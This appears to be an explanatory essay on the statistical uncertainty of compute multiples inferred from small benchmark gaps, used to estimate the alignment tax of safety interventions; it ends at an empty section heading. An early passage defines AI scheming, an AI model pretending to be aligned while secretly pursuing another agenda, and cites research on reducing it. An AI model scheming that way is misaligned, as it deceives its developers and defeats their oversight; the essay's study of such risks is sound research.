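# Statistical uncertainty in compute multiples inferred from small benchmark differences

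## What a compute multiple measures and why its error matters

A compute multiple expresses the effect of a change in how developers train an AI model as an amount of training compute, the total arithmetic done to train the model. Developers of large language models use compute multiples to decide which changes to keep. Safety researchers can use them to estimate an alignment tax, which is the capability a developer gives up, or the extra resources it needs, to train a model with an alignment intervention (a change meant to make the model's aims match the ones its developer intended). The estimate often starts from two scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and the scores may differ by only a point or two. Even a tenfold increase in compute may add only a few points, so a small error in either score produces a large error in the multiple.

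### Why anyone wants the price in advance

The EA Forum's reference entry *alignment tax* defines the tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. It credits Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax, which are to get developers to bear it, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and to reduce it. Both are easier for someone who knows roughly how large the tax is.

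The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from development costs (researchers' time, payment for human feedback) and from delay before release. A compute multiple captures the lost performance and any extra training compute the intervention uses, but not development costs or delay. The essay measures lost performance by the extra compute needed when the model is used. For example, if matching the old performance requires generating two answers to every question and keeping the better one, the tax is 100%. Measuring the same loss in training compute suits a decision that a developer has to make before training.

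The tolerable tax depends on the use. According to the essay, even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch to a cheaper model. The essay suggests that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and don't compete for customers. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly distinguishes between performance, cost and date competitiveness, and also worries that unaligned AIs will outcompete aligned ones.

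The worry matters most where the benefit of an intervention is hard to observe. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) proposes some fairly simple ways to make it less likely, such as training on tasks with shorter time horizons, or more intensive adversarial training (training on situations chosen to provoke bad behaviour) before the model understands its own circumstances. But Carlsmith also expects strong incentives in the other direction, because companies want AI that pursues long-term goals, such as a year's profit, and the safer short-horizon methods may not be "suitably competitive". Whether they are competitive depends partly on how much compute they require. A developer that would accept short-horizon training if it took 5% of its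 compute might well refuse it at 50%.

There are already safety interventions whose effect on capability could be measured. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. On questions about situations like those in the documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Tice and colleagues note that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique when its "tax" is low, where the tax includes both lost capability and the difficulty of implementation.

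Developers already test changes at small scale before a full run, and they can test an alignment intervention the same way. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training models of several sizes with the proposed change, comparing them with the current baseline at each size, and adding accepted changes to the next baseline. The small AI company Magic describes a similar procedure in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). For each change, it trains three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and it keeps the change if the fitted trend suggests that it will help at scale. Developers test on small models because large ones are expensive to train. Magic estimates that training a model as capable as its largest would cost over $100 million with the recipe of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, so developers would not want to train such a model twice to measure the effect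 of a safety measure.

### Compute ratio and compute multiple

The comparison is between a baseline recipe, which is the training procedure without the alignment intervention, and a treated recipe, which is the same procedure with it. Researchers usually count training compute in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and approximate the total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens (word fragments). For the models of Tice and colleagues, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the total is about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

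A scaling curve shows how the baseline recipe's score or loss changes with training compute. Loss here means validation loss, the model's average prediction error per token on text held out of training, so lower is better. Developers train a scaling ladder, a series of baseline models of increasing size, and fit a smooth curve through the results. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) used four models, from 34 million to 254 million parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) instead took the curve from the baseline's own training runs, recording the loss about 100 times along the way. Both papers were about removing dangerous or specialised knowledge from models rather than scheming, but the conversion works the same way.

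With a curve in hand, one can read it backwards. Take the treated model's result, find the amount of compute at which the baseline recipe would have reached it, and compare that with the compute the treated model actually used:

compute ratio = compute the baseline needs to match the treated model ÷ compute the treated model used

compute multiple = 1 ÷ compute ratio

A ratio below 1, or equivalently a multiple above 1, means the intervention made the model worse. If the multiple is 1.5, the treated model performs like a baseline with two thirds of the compute. A multiple below 1, such as 0.9, means the intervention helped. For example, when Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of a training set and kept the compute fixed, the model spent more of its training on everything else. Its general knowledge improved by the equivalent of 10% more compute, which is a ratio of 1.10 and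 a multiple of 0.91.

Converting a gap in loss to a compute multiple is useful because the gap alone has no fixed meaning. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering the loss from 10 to 9, where the model is barely better than guessing, takes far less compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. Roland and colleagues make the same point about comparisons across datasets and model sizes, where equal gaps in loss correspond to different gaps in compute.

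Papers report compute multiples in different forms, and the direction is easy to get wrong. The table shows some published figures, and the worked example described below, in the same form.

| Figure as reported | Compute ratio | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 5% compute penalty, general knowledge (Shilov and colleagues) | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 38% compute penalty, subjects close to biology (Shilov and colleagues) | 0.62 | 1.61 |
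| Efficiency gain of 0.94, a rejected network layout (Microsoft AI) | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Compute ratio of 0.94, general performance on children's stories (Roland and colleagues) | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Effective-compute multiplier of 48, against DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code (Magic) | 48 | 0.02 |
| Worked example | 0.63 | 1.58 |

In the row for Magic, a "multiplier" above 1 means an improvement, as with the compute ratio. A reader who mistook the 48 for a compute multiple would conclude that the new recipe was far worse than the old one.

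The size of a percentage penalty also depends on which recipe's compute it is measured against. Shilov and colleagues use "5% penalty" to mean that the baseline could have reached the same result with 5% less compute. Measured against the baseline instead, the treated recipe used about 5% more compute than the baseline needed. The difference between the two percentages hardly matters at this size, and it is smaller than a discrepancy in the same paper, which gives the penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The difference grows with the penalty, so 38% less by the first measure is 61% more by the second.

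A compute multiple also depends on how compute is measured. Microsoft AI tested a network layout that scored 0.94 in arithmetic operations but only 0.73 in training time, because the hardware ran it less efficiently. These scores correspond to multiples of 1.06 and 1.37. The two figures should be close for an intervention that only changes the training data, but one that changes the network's structure or the training algorithm probably needs both.

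### A one-point gap

Suppose a developer trains one model with each recipe, using equal compute, and tests both on the same 1,000 questions. The baseline model answers 70% correctly and the treated model 69%. Only one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions. The developer knows from earlier work that scores from runs of a single recipe vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The developer also knows that the baseline's local slope, the rate at which its score rises with compute near this level, is 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

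The lost point is a fifth of the gain expected from a tenfold increase in compute. Because the curve is logarithmic in compute, this corresponds to a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.58. Taken at face value, this point estimate (the single best guess) means that the treated model performs like a baseline with 63% of the compute.

The gap, though, is just ten questions, with 700 correct answers against 690. If the treated model had answered five more correctly, the estimate would have been 1.26, and with five fewer it would have been 2.0. The estimate's reliability therefore depends heavily on how easily five answers could have been different.

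The standard deviation describes how widely scores scatter around their average. If the developer trained the baseline recipe many times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the model's starting values and often the order of its data), the scores would differ from run to run. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the usual bell-shaped spread, about two thirds of the runs would land within 0.7 points of the average and about 95% within 1.4 points. Half a point, the five questions above, is well within this scatter.

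A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, which describes how far the estimate would typically move if someone repeated the whole measurement. A single run estimates the recipe's average score with a standard error of 0.7 point from this source. Averaging four runs halves this to 0.35 point, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If four baseline runs averaged 70.0%, the interval would go from 69.3% to 70.7%. Across many repetitions of the experiment, intervals built this way would contain the true value about 95% of the time. When the interval for a gap between two models includes zero, the gap is not statistically significant. The data are then compatible with no difference, and also with every other value inside the interval.

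Error in the worked example comes from chance differences between runs, the benchmark's limited sample of questions, and the estimate of the slope. With these errors combined, the 95% interval for the compute multiple runs from below 1 to above 5. A multiple of 1 means the intervention doesn't change the model's performance, and a lower multiple means it improves it. A multiple above 5 means the treated model performs like a baseline with less than a fifth of the compute.

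### Two ways to misreport it

The obvious mistake is to report a 58% alignment tax. The arithmetic does give that number, but once it is in a summary, people will quote it without the interval. A developer using something like the 10% limit in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* would immediately drop the intervention. If the intervention did make scheming less likely, the developer would have lost that benefit because of a net difference of ten questions, which a second pair of training runs might well reverse.

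The opposite mistake is to conclude that there is no tax because the one-point gap is not statistically significant. This may be the worse of the two mistakes, though it sounds more careful, because a weaker experiment makes "no tax" easier to report. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the same gap would be even less likely to reach significance. The data are also consistent with a fivefold tax. To support a claim that the tax is small, the developer has to set a limit in advance and show that the whole plausible range lies below it, using a non-inferiority test.

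Published work can come close to claiming "no tax" without a significance test. Tice and colleagues found that their intervention lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, from 49% to between 45% and 47%, and called the tax "minimal". Whether it is minimal depends on how steeply that average rises with compute. If the average rises 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the loss would equal a compute multiple of roughly 1.3 to 1.6. At the worked example's 5 points, it would be 2.5 to 6.3. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, which made it impractical to repeat runs with different seeds, a limit they acknowledge. Random variation between runs may therefore have exaggerated the drop or hidden part of it.

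## Converting a score gap into a compute multiple

The steps are the same for a validation loss as for a benchmark score. Researchers train a ladder of baseline models, fit a curve to their results, find the compute at which the curve reaches the treated model's result, and divide the treated model's compute by that amount.

Only the baseline recipe needs a ladder. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), which compares training algorithms this way, notes that the estimate depends on the baseline's curve and not on any curve for the new method. A developer that already has a baseline ladder can therefore get an estimate from a single run of the new method, although one run doesn't show how much chance affected the result.

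The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a typical ladder. Reflection trained models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any given token) before training a final model with 23 billion. Every model on the ladder got the same number of training tokens per parameter. Reflection found little useful signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters.

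The small runs also have to resemble the large one in how often they repeat data. Beam's final run repeats some datasets many times, but a small model's shorter run would use mostly fresh text. Reflection therefore cut the data available to the smaller models so that they repeated it about as often. Repetition probably matters for alignment interventions too, because a model trained once on a set of alignment documents may respond differently from one trained on it ten times.

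### Reading a loss curve backwards

For validation loss, Reflection fits a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and a is a positive constant. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises, and c is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches but never reaches. Solving for C gives the compute at which the baseline would reach a given loss L:

matching compute = ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

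Reflection divides this by the compute the new model used and calls the result compute efficiency, which is another name for the compute ratio. It treats changes of less than 5% as noise. *SNOO* (2025) uses the same formula but writes the exponent as −b, with b positive, so anyone who borrows a fitted exponent should check its sign.

If the two models used equal compute and the baseline model's loss lies on the curve, the constant a cancels out:

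compute multiple = ((treated loss − c) / (baseline loss − c))^(−1/b)

A published fit shows how sensitive the compute multiple is to small differences in loss. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien et al., 2026) tested a new way for language models to keep track of word order. Its baseline models had 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and the curve fitted to their losses had a floor of 0.641 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) and an exponent b of −0.0574. The largest baseline model had a loss of about 2.32, which is 1.68 above the floor. Suppose an intervention had raised this loss to 2.33. The distance from the floor would grow by only 0.6%, but −1/b is 17.4, so the compute multiple would be (1.69/1.68)^17.4, or about 1.11. The multiple also depends on the floor, which is hard to estimate from a handful of models.

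Fitted curves usually miss their data points slightly. If the baseline model's loss were above the curve, that error would inflate the intervention's apparent compute penalty. Roland and colleagues avoid this by also using the curve to convert the baseline's final loss to compute, then dividing by that value, so the baseline always has a ratio of exactly 1.

### Interpolating between ladder points

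A developer can also convert a score gap without the formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) joins neighbouring ladder points with straight lines and reads the matching compute off them. Beyond either end of the ladder, it extends the nearest line. This method needs no estimate of the floor, and it fits the measured points exactly.

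Linear interpolation between adjacent model sizes on the ladder overstates the compute the baseline would need to reach a given loss, because the real curve lies below the straight line. For an intervention that reduces capability, this makes the reduction look smaller than it is. Karypis and colleagues point out that the effect is small on the ladder of Ferbach and colleagues, which has nine sizes, each using roughly two to seven times the compute of the one before. The steps on Karypis and colleagues' own ladder were tenfold or more, so they interpolated against the logarithm of compute, where the curve is much straighter.

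The choice of axis can change the estimated multiple a lot. For example, if a treated model used 10²¹ operations to match a baseline that used half as many, the true multiple would be 2. On the fitted curve of Karypis and colleagues, with ladder points at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations, interpolating in raw compute would give 1.35, and interpolating in log compute would give 1.94.

With log compute, using a fitted curve instead of straight lines changed Karypis and colleagues' estimates by at most 0.009 at any model size. But the effect at the largest size was only about 0.03, so even a difference this small is worth reporting when effects are very small.

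A compute multiple is in one respect easier to estimate when a change lowers the score than when it raises it. A treated model that scores worse than a baseline with equal compute matches a smaller baseline, which falls inside the ladder as long as the ladder reaches low enough. If the change improves the score at the top of the ladder, no baseline model matches the result, and the developer has to extend the curve past its last point.

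### The local rule for benchmark scores

Benchmark scores don't follow a power law, but over a short stretch a score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If the local slope is s points per tenfold increase, cutting the baseline's compute by a factor M lowers its score by s × log₁₀ M. Setting this equal to the gap between the two models and solving for M gives

compute multiple = 10^(gap / slope)

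The table applies the rule to a gap of one point and then to a gap that could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points.

| Local slope (points per tenfold compute) | Multiple for a 1-point gap | Multiple for a gap of 0 to 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 1 to 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 to 100 |

Doubling the score gap squares the compute multiple. If the gap is uncertain by one point in either direction, the multiple on a steep benchmark could be anywhere from 1 to 1.6, which might be precise enough for a decision. The same uncertainty gives a range of 1 to 2.5 in the worked example, where the slope is 5, and 1 to 100 when the slope is 1.

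Slopes can differ this much within one set of models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for ordinary language models at five compute budgets, the largest about 17 times the smallest. Between those two budgets, accuracy rose by 12.3 points on SciQ (science exam questions), 6.6 on PIQA (physical common sense) and 1.3 on SIQA (reasoning about social situations). The slopes are therefore about 10, 5 and 1 points per tenfold increase in compute. A lost point would correspond to a compute multiple of about 1.26 on SciQ and about 9 on SIQA.

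These slopes are averages over the whole range, and the changes from one budget to the next are much less regular. PIQA accuracy fell by 0.3 points between the two smallest budgets. A slope calculated from two neighbouring models could be badly wrong, or even negative.

### Where accuracy curves are flat

Over a wide enough range of compute, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. Very small models guess, so their scores stay close to chance, and very large ones have almost nothing left to gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a logistic curve to relate a model's score to its general capability, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same shape for scores against log compute. With x for the logarithm (base 10) of compute, the curve is

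score = chance + (ceiling − chance) × p, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

The number p runs from 0 to 1 and gives how far the score has climbed from chance to the ceiling. It passes one half at x = m, and k sets how quickly it rises. The slope is

local slope = k × (ceiling − chance) × p × (1 − p)

This is largest halfway up, where p × (1 − p) is a quarter, and it shrinks to zero at both ends.

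The table uses a hypothetical benchmark with four answer options, so chance is 25%, and assumes a ceiling of 95% and k = 1. It shows what happens when an intervention lowers the score by one point at different places on the curve. The third column uses the local rule, and the last gives the exact answer from the curve.

| Baseline score | Local slope | Multiple, local rule | Multiple, whole curve |
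|---|---|---|---|
| 25.7% | 0.7 | 28 | none |
| 28.5% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 17.5 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 91.5% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 94.3% | 0.7 | 28 | 8.0 |

Losing one point corresponds to a compute multiple of 1.14 in the middle of the curve and 8 near the top. The local rule assumes that the slope stays the same all the way back to the matching baseline. Near the ceiling, the curve gets steeper on the way back, so the rule overstates the multiple, by more than a factor of three in the table's last row. Near chance, the curve gets flatter and the rule understates the multiple. A model that starts at 25.7% and loses a point falls below chance, so no baseline on this curve would match it. The rule is fine for small multiples, but once it gives an answer of 5 or 10, it's better to fit the whole curve, if the ladder is long enough. The hundredfold figure in the earlier table is best read as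 a sign that the benchmark can't measure the multiple.

Researchers comparing models often drop benchmarks where scores are too close to chance. Wang and colleagues excluded WinoGrande, where their models scored 50.8% at the largest of the five budgets and guessing would score 50%. They also excluded BoolQ, where accuracy fell as compute rose. With a negative slope, the local rule would turn a lost point into an apparent improvement. *SMELT* (2026) compares two model designs in 96 pairs on MMLU, a broad exam with four answer options. Because comparisons near chance are unstable, it counts wins only among the 30 pairs in which the baseline scored at least 10 points above chance. On the hypothetical curve above, the slope at 10 points above chance would already be about half its maximum.

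The score expected from chance isn't always obvious. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) estimates it for multiple-choice tests by training ten very small models and averaging their scores.

The ceiling on a benchmark score is usually below 100%, because some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average error rate of 3.3% across ten commonly used datasets, and 23.7% for one dataset with poor labelling guidelines. At 3.3%, a model that knew every answer would score about 97%, so a model scoring 95% would have about two points left to gain rather than the five it seems to have.

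These errors persist because nobody goes back to fix them. Land (2026) reports in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that developers of new benchmarks often copy questions from old ones, errors included. Land used the answers of 114 models to flag suspicious questions in seven benchmarks. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Land also found that a leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, while its peers agreed 38% of the time. It may have seen the test data during training. Near the ceiling, a lost point might therefore mean only that the treated model has memorised fewer wrong answers, which is not a loss of capability.

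Scores on some benchmarks change little with scale even though they are, or seem to be, some way from both the floor and the ceiling. On SIQA, the models score 37% to 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options, so they may be too small for it. Scores on other benchmarks may depend more on the training data than on the amount of compute. Whatever the reason, a developer can see the problem in the baseline ladder before training any treated model. Wang and colleagues screened eleven benchmarks this way and kept the eight on which accuracy rose with compute and the scores weren't too noisy.

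### When the two curves are not parallel

The compute multiple describes how much less compute the baseline recipe could have used and still matched the treated model. A developer that wants to keep the intervention may care more about how much extra compute the treated recipe needs to match the baseline. The two numbers are equal only if the recipes' curves are parallel on a log-compute axis.

The curves are parallel if the horizontal distance between them is the same at every level of performance. For instance, suppose an intervention spends 20% of every training run on material that teaches the model nothing the benchmark tests. The treated model then performs like a baseline trained with 80% of the compute. At every scale, the treated recipe needs 25% more compute to match the baseline, which is a multiple of 1.25. The gap in points can still change, because two S-shaped curves a fixed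 horizontal distance apart get closer in score near the ceiling.

If the curves have different slopes, the formula should use the treated recipe's slope, because the developer has to move along that recipe's curve to recover the lost point. In the worked example, the baseline's slope of 5 gives a multiple of 1.58, which is correct only if the treated slope is also 5. If the treated slope is 4, the treated recipe needs 1.78 times the compute, and if it is 2.5, it needs 2.5 times. If an intervention raises the floor of the loss curve, the multiple keeps growing with scale, and beyond some point no amount of compute lets the treated recipe catch up.

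Wang and colleagues compared ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in masked words, and measured the compute gap in both directions. One kind of diffusion model trained with 10²⁰ operations matched an ordinary model trained with 12.8 times less compute. But when they extended the diffusion models' curve to the loss of an ordinary model trained with 10²⁰ operations, the diffusion model needed only 10.5 times as much compute. They attribute the difference to the diffusion models' slightly steeper curve, which has an exponent of −0.066 against −0.062. They prefer the 12.8 because it stays within the range of models they trained, while the 10.5 relies on extending a curve several times beyond their largest run. That's a good reason to trust the 12.8 more, but someone planning to train a diffusion model as good as an existing ordinary one would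 need the 10.5.

Curves that diverge or converge seem to be common. Ferbach and colleagues found that as models grew, the advantage of Muon, a newer training algorithm, shrank relative to the standard one, while the advantage of one version of their own algorithm rose to about 40%. Microsoft AI warns that the benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish with scale. But the curves of Karypis and colleagues were nearly parallel, with fitted exponents within 0.5% of each other.

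Some researchers build into the fit the assumption that the compute multiple is the same at every size. *Puro-2B* (2026) trains two recipes at five sizes each and fits all ten results together, with a single factor of 1.19 separating the recipes. Pooling the runs makes good use of a small budget, but it can't show whether the factor changes with size. The paper acknowledges that applying the 1.19 to a larger run assumes the factor still holds there.

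The developer in the worked example has only one treated model, so it can't tell whether the curves are parallel. The 1.58 estimates how much compute the baseline recipe could have saved at that size. To use it as the compute multiple needed to catch up, or as a forecast for a larger model, the developer would need treated models at two or three other sizes on the ladder to see whether the multiple changes.

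## Measuring the error that comes from the benchmark

The one-point gap in the worked example comes from 1,000 questions that each model answered once. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different gap. A second attempt at the same questions would too, because language models usually generate answers partly at random and may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Question noise is the error from using a limited sample of questions, and answer noise is the error from using a limited sample of answers to each. Asking each question many times reduces answer noise but not question noise.

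### Splitting the noise in one score

Suppose a model has a probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, splits the variance of its score on a randomly chosen question (the standard deviation squared) into two parts:

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance in the model's expected score from question to question produces question noise, and the average variance in its score on the same question produces answer noise. When answers are marked right or wrong, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's average accuracy.

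For example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest. Its expected accuracy is 70%, and its total variance is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from differences between questions and 0.17 from randomness in the model's answers. A model that always gets the same 70% of the questions right also has a total variance of 0.21, but all of it comes from differences between questions. One attempt per question is enough to estimate the total variance, but not to distinguish these two models.

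The standard error of a score on N independent questions follows directly:

standard error of one score = √(p(1 − p) / N)

In the worked example, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points, for the baseline model and 1.46 points for the treated model.

### From one score to a difference

If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

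unpaired standard error = √(1.45² + 1.46²) ≈ 2.1 points

The 95% interval for the gap would then run from about −3 to 5 points.

But both models answered the same questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each question, which is 1 if only the baseline model is right, −1 if only the treated model is right, and 0 otherwise. With A and B for the two models' scores on a question,

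variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the models tend to get the same questions right. For right-or-wrong answers there is a simpler form, where d is the share of questions that only one model gets right and g is the gap between the scores:

paired standard error = √((d − g²) / N) = √((0.10 − 0.01²) / 1,000) ≈ 1.0 point

The interval for the gap shrinks to about −1 to 3 points. Without pairing, the developer would need more than four times as many questions to get an interval this narrow.

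*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended paired errors for language models and called the improvement "free", since it only requires keeping the results for each question. Pairing usually helps less than it does in the worked example. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Pairing helps more when the two models are more similar, so it is especially useful for comparing two versions of one recipe.

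### The questions on which the models disagree

A table with two rows and two columns holds everything the paired comparison uses.

| | Treated model right | Treated model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model right | 645 | 55 | 700 |
| Baseline model wrong | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

If the two models were equally accurate, each of the 100 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The statistician McNemar proposed a test of this in 1947, which compares the squared difference between the two counts with their sum:

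(55 − 45)² / (55 + 45) = 1

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 55 to 45, in either direction, would happen by chance about 37% of the time.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for a loss of accuracy and calculates the coin-toss probability exactly. In the worked example, that probability is 18%. The test would detect a loss only if the baseline model won at least 59 of 100 disagreements, a gap of 1.8 points.

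The 900 questions on which the models agree don't affect the test result. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to produce a disagreement, and they cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by almost half while keeping most of the disagreements. A developer who did this before calculating a compute multiple would also have to measure the local slope on the reduced set, because the same loss amounts to more points once those questions are removed.

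How often two similar models disagree varies by benchmark. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. The median pair disagreed on 12% of questions. The median was 14% on MMLU but 4.8% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. For 1,000 questions, the MMLU and GPQA rates give paired standard errors of about 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points, so a harder benchmark can have the smaller error. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the scores were exactly equal, the two models still got different questions right.

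The worked example's 10% is close to Singh's median but may be too low, because two models trained separately will probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. The developer should count the disagreements, which takes no extra work once the results for each question are recorded.

### What repeated answers can reduce

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured how large the two kinds of noise are in practice. Wang used millions of individual results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments to calculate the paired noise for every pair of models on each benchmark. The data for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, included about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, enough to estimate each pᵢ closely. Some other benchmarks had only one answer per question, which is enough to calculate the total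 noise but not to separate it into the two kinds.

When each model answers each question once, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the score and N is the number of questions. Sida Wang explains this by how difficulty varies across questions. If two models each have probability u of answering a question correctly, they disagree on it with probability 2u(1 − u). On real benchmarks, u is near 0 or 1 for many questions, and its values roughly follow a distribution over which 2u(1 − u) averages to p(1 − p).

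The rule is useful for judging a published gap when only the two scores are available. It would put the error in the worked example at 1.45 points instead of 1.0, because it implies that two models scoring about 70% disagree on 21% of the questions. Multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance are an exception, because the paired noise is larger and pairing helps less.

Wang also found that answer noise usually contributes more than question noise to the noise in a difference. On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. The gap is larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. For 150 models on this benchmark, the companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives a typical paired standard error of 1.9 points and a standard error from questions of only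 0.22 points.

If each model answers each question K times independently, the answer variance is divided by K and the question variance stays the same. The table shows the effect on SWE-bench Verified and on the worked example, assuming the example's question error is half its answer error.

| Answers per question from each model | SWE-bench Verified (points) | Worked example (points) |
|---|---|---|
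| 1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Sixteen answers would therefore halve the error in the worked example, and going from 16 to 64 would hardly help. If the models in the example gave the same answers every time, all of the 1.0-point error would be question noise, and repeating the questions wouldn't help at all.

The calculation has to use the average of the repeated answers to each question. Treating 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions as 16,000 separate questions would make the error look far too small, as Miller warns. An average of only a few answers still contains some answer noise, so the spread of those averages overstates question noise. Sida Wang corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the remaining answer noise. Without the correction, estimates of the paired question variance on MATH500 from five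 answers per question were off by about 70%.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, a developer can score the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This removes answer noise completely, so it works better than repeating the questions.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, mostly turns answer noise into question noise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The answer variance disappears, but the question variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Sida Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about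 short programs. Answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, with about the same total. Kübler and colleagues point out that temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers, because tiny rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer processes at the same time.

Averaging measures how often a single answer is right. An intervention that made a model's answers more varied could lower that average without making a majority vote over several attempts less accurate.

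### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or include several versions of one problem. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group as the unit of sampling. For a paired comparison, the developer takes each question's difference, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each group. The standard error is then

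clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals) / N

Miller found that clustering raised the standard error of a single score by 10% on RACE-H, a set of English reading exams, and roughly tripled it on DROP, where many questions share a passage.

When every group has m questions, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups, and is 0 if sharing a group makes no difference. If the worked example's 1,000 questions came from 200 passages with five questions each, a ρ of 0.1 would raise the paired error from 1.0 to about 1.2 points, and a ρ of 0.5 would raise it to 1.7.

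Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. With the correlation of about 0.74, the formula predicts that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was about 3.5. Qiu attributes the difference to the limited pool of templates, because drawing 100 of them used up much of it and those samples therefore varied less than the formula assumes. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical correlation between programming tasks from the same project was much lower, at 0.034.

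These correlations describe one model's score. A paired comparison needs the ρ of the differences between the two models' scores, which may be smaller because a confusing passage hurts both models. It could also be large, for instance if an intervention damages knowledge of a single subject. Kotawala tested whether MMLU-Pro was big enough to reliably separate each of the top ten models from the next one down. The benchmark was too small for four of the nine pairs when Kotawala treated questions as independent, and for six when Kotawala grouped them by the 14 subjects.

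Clustered errors are unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals made by resampling whole groups contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, but only 53% with two programming projects, because two projects are too few to show how much projects differ. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier models' results on a wider range of groups.

### Very small benchmarks

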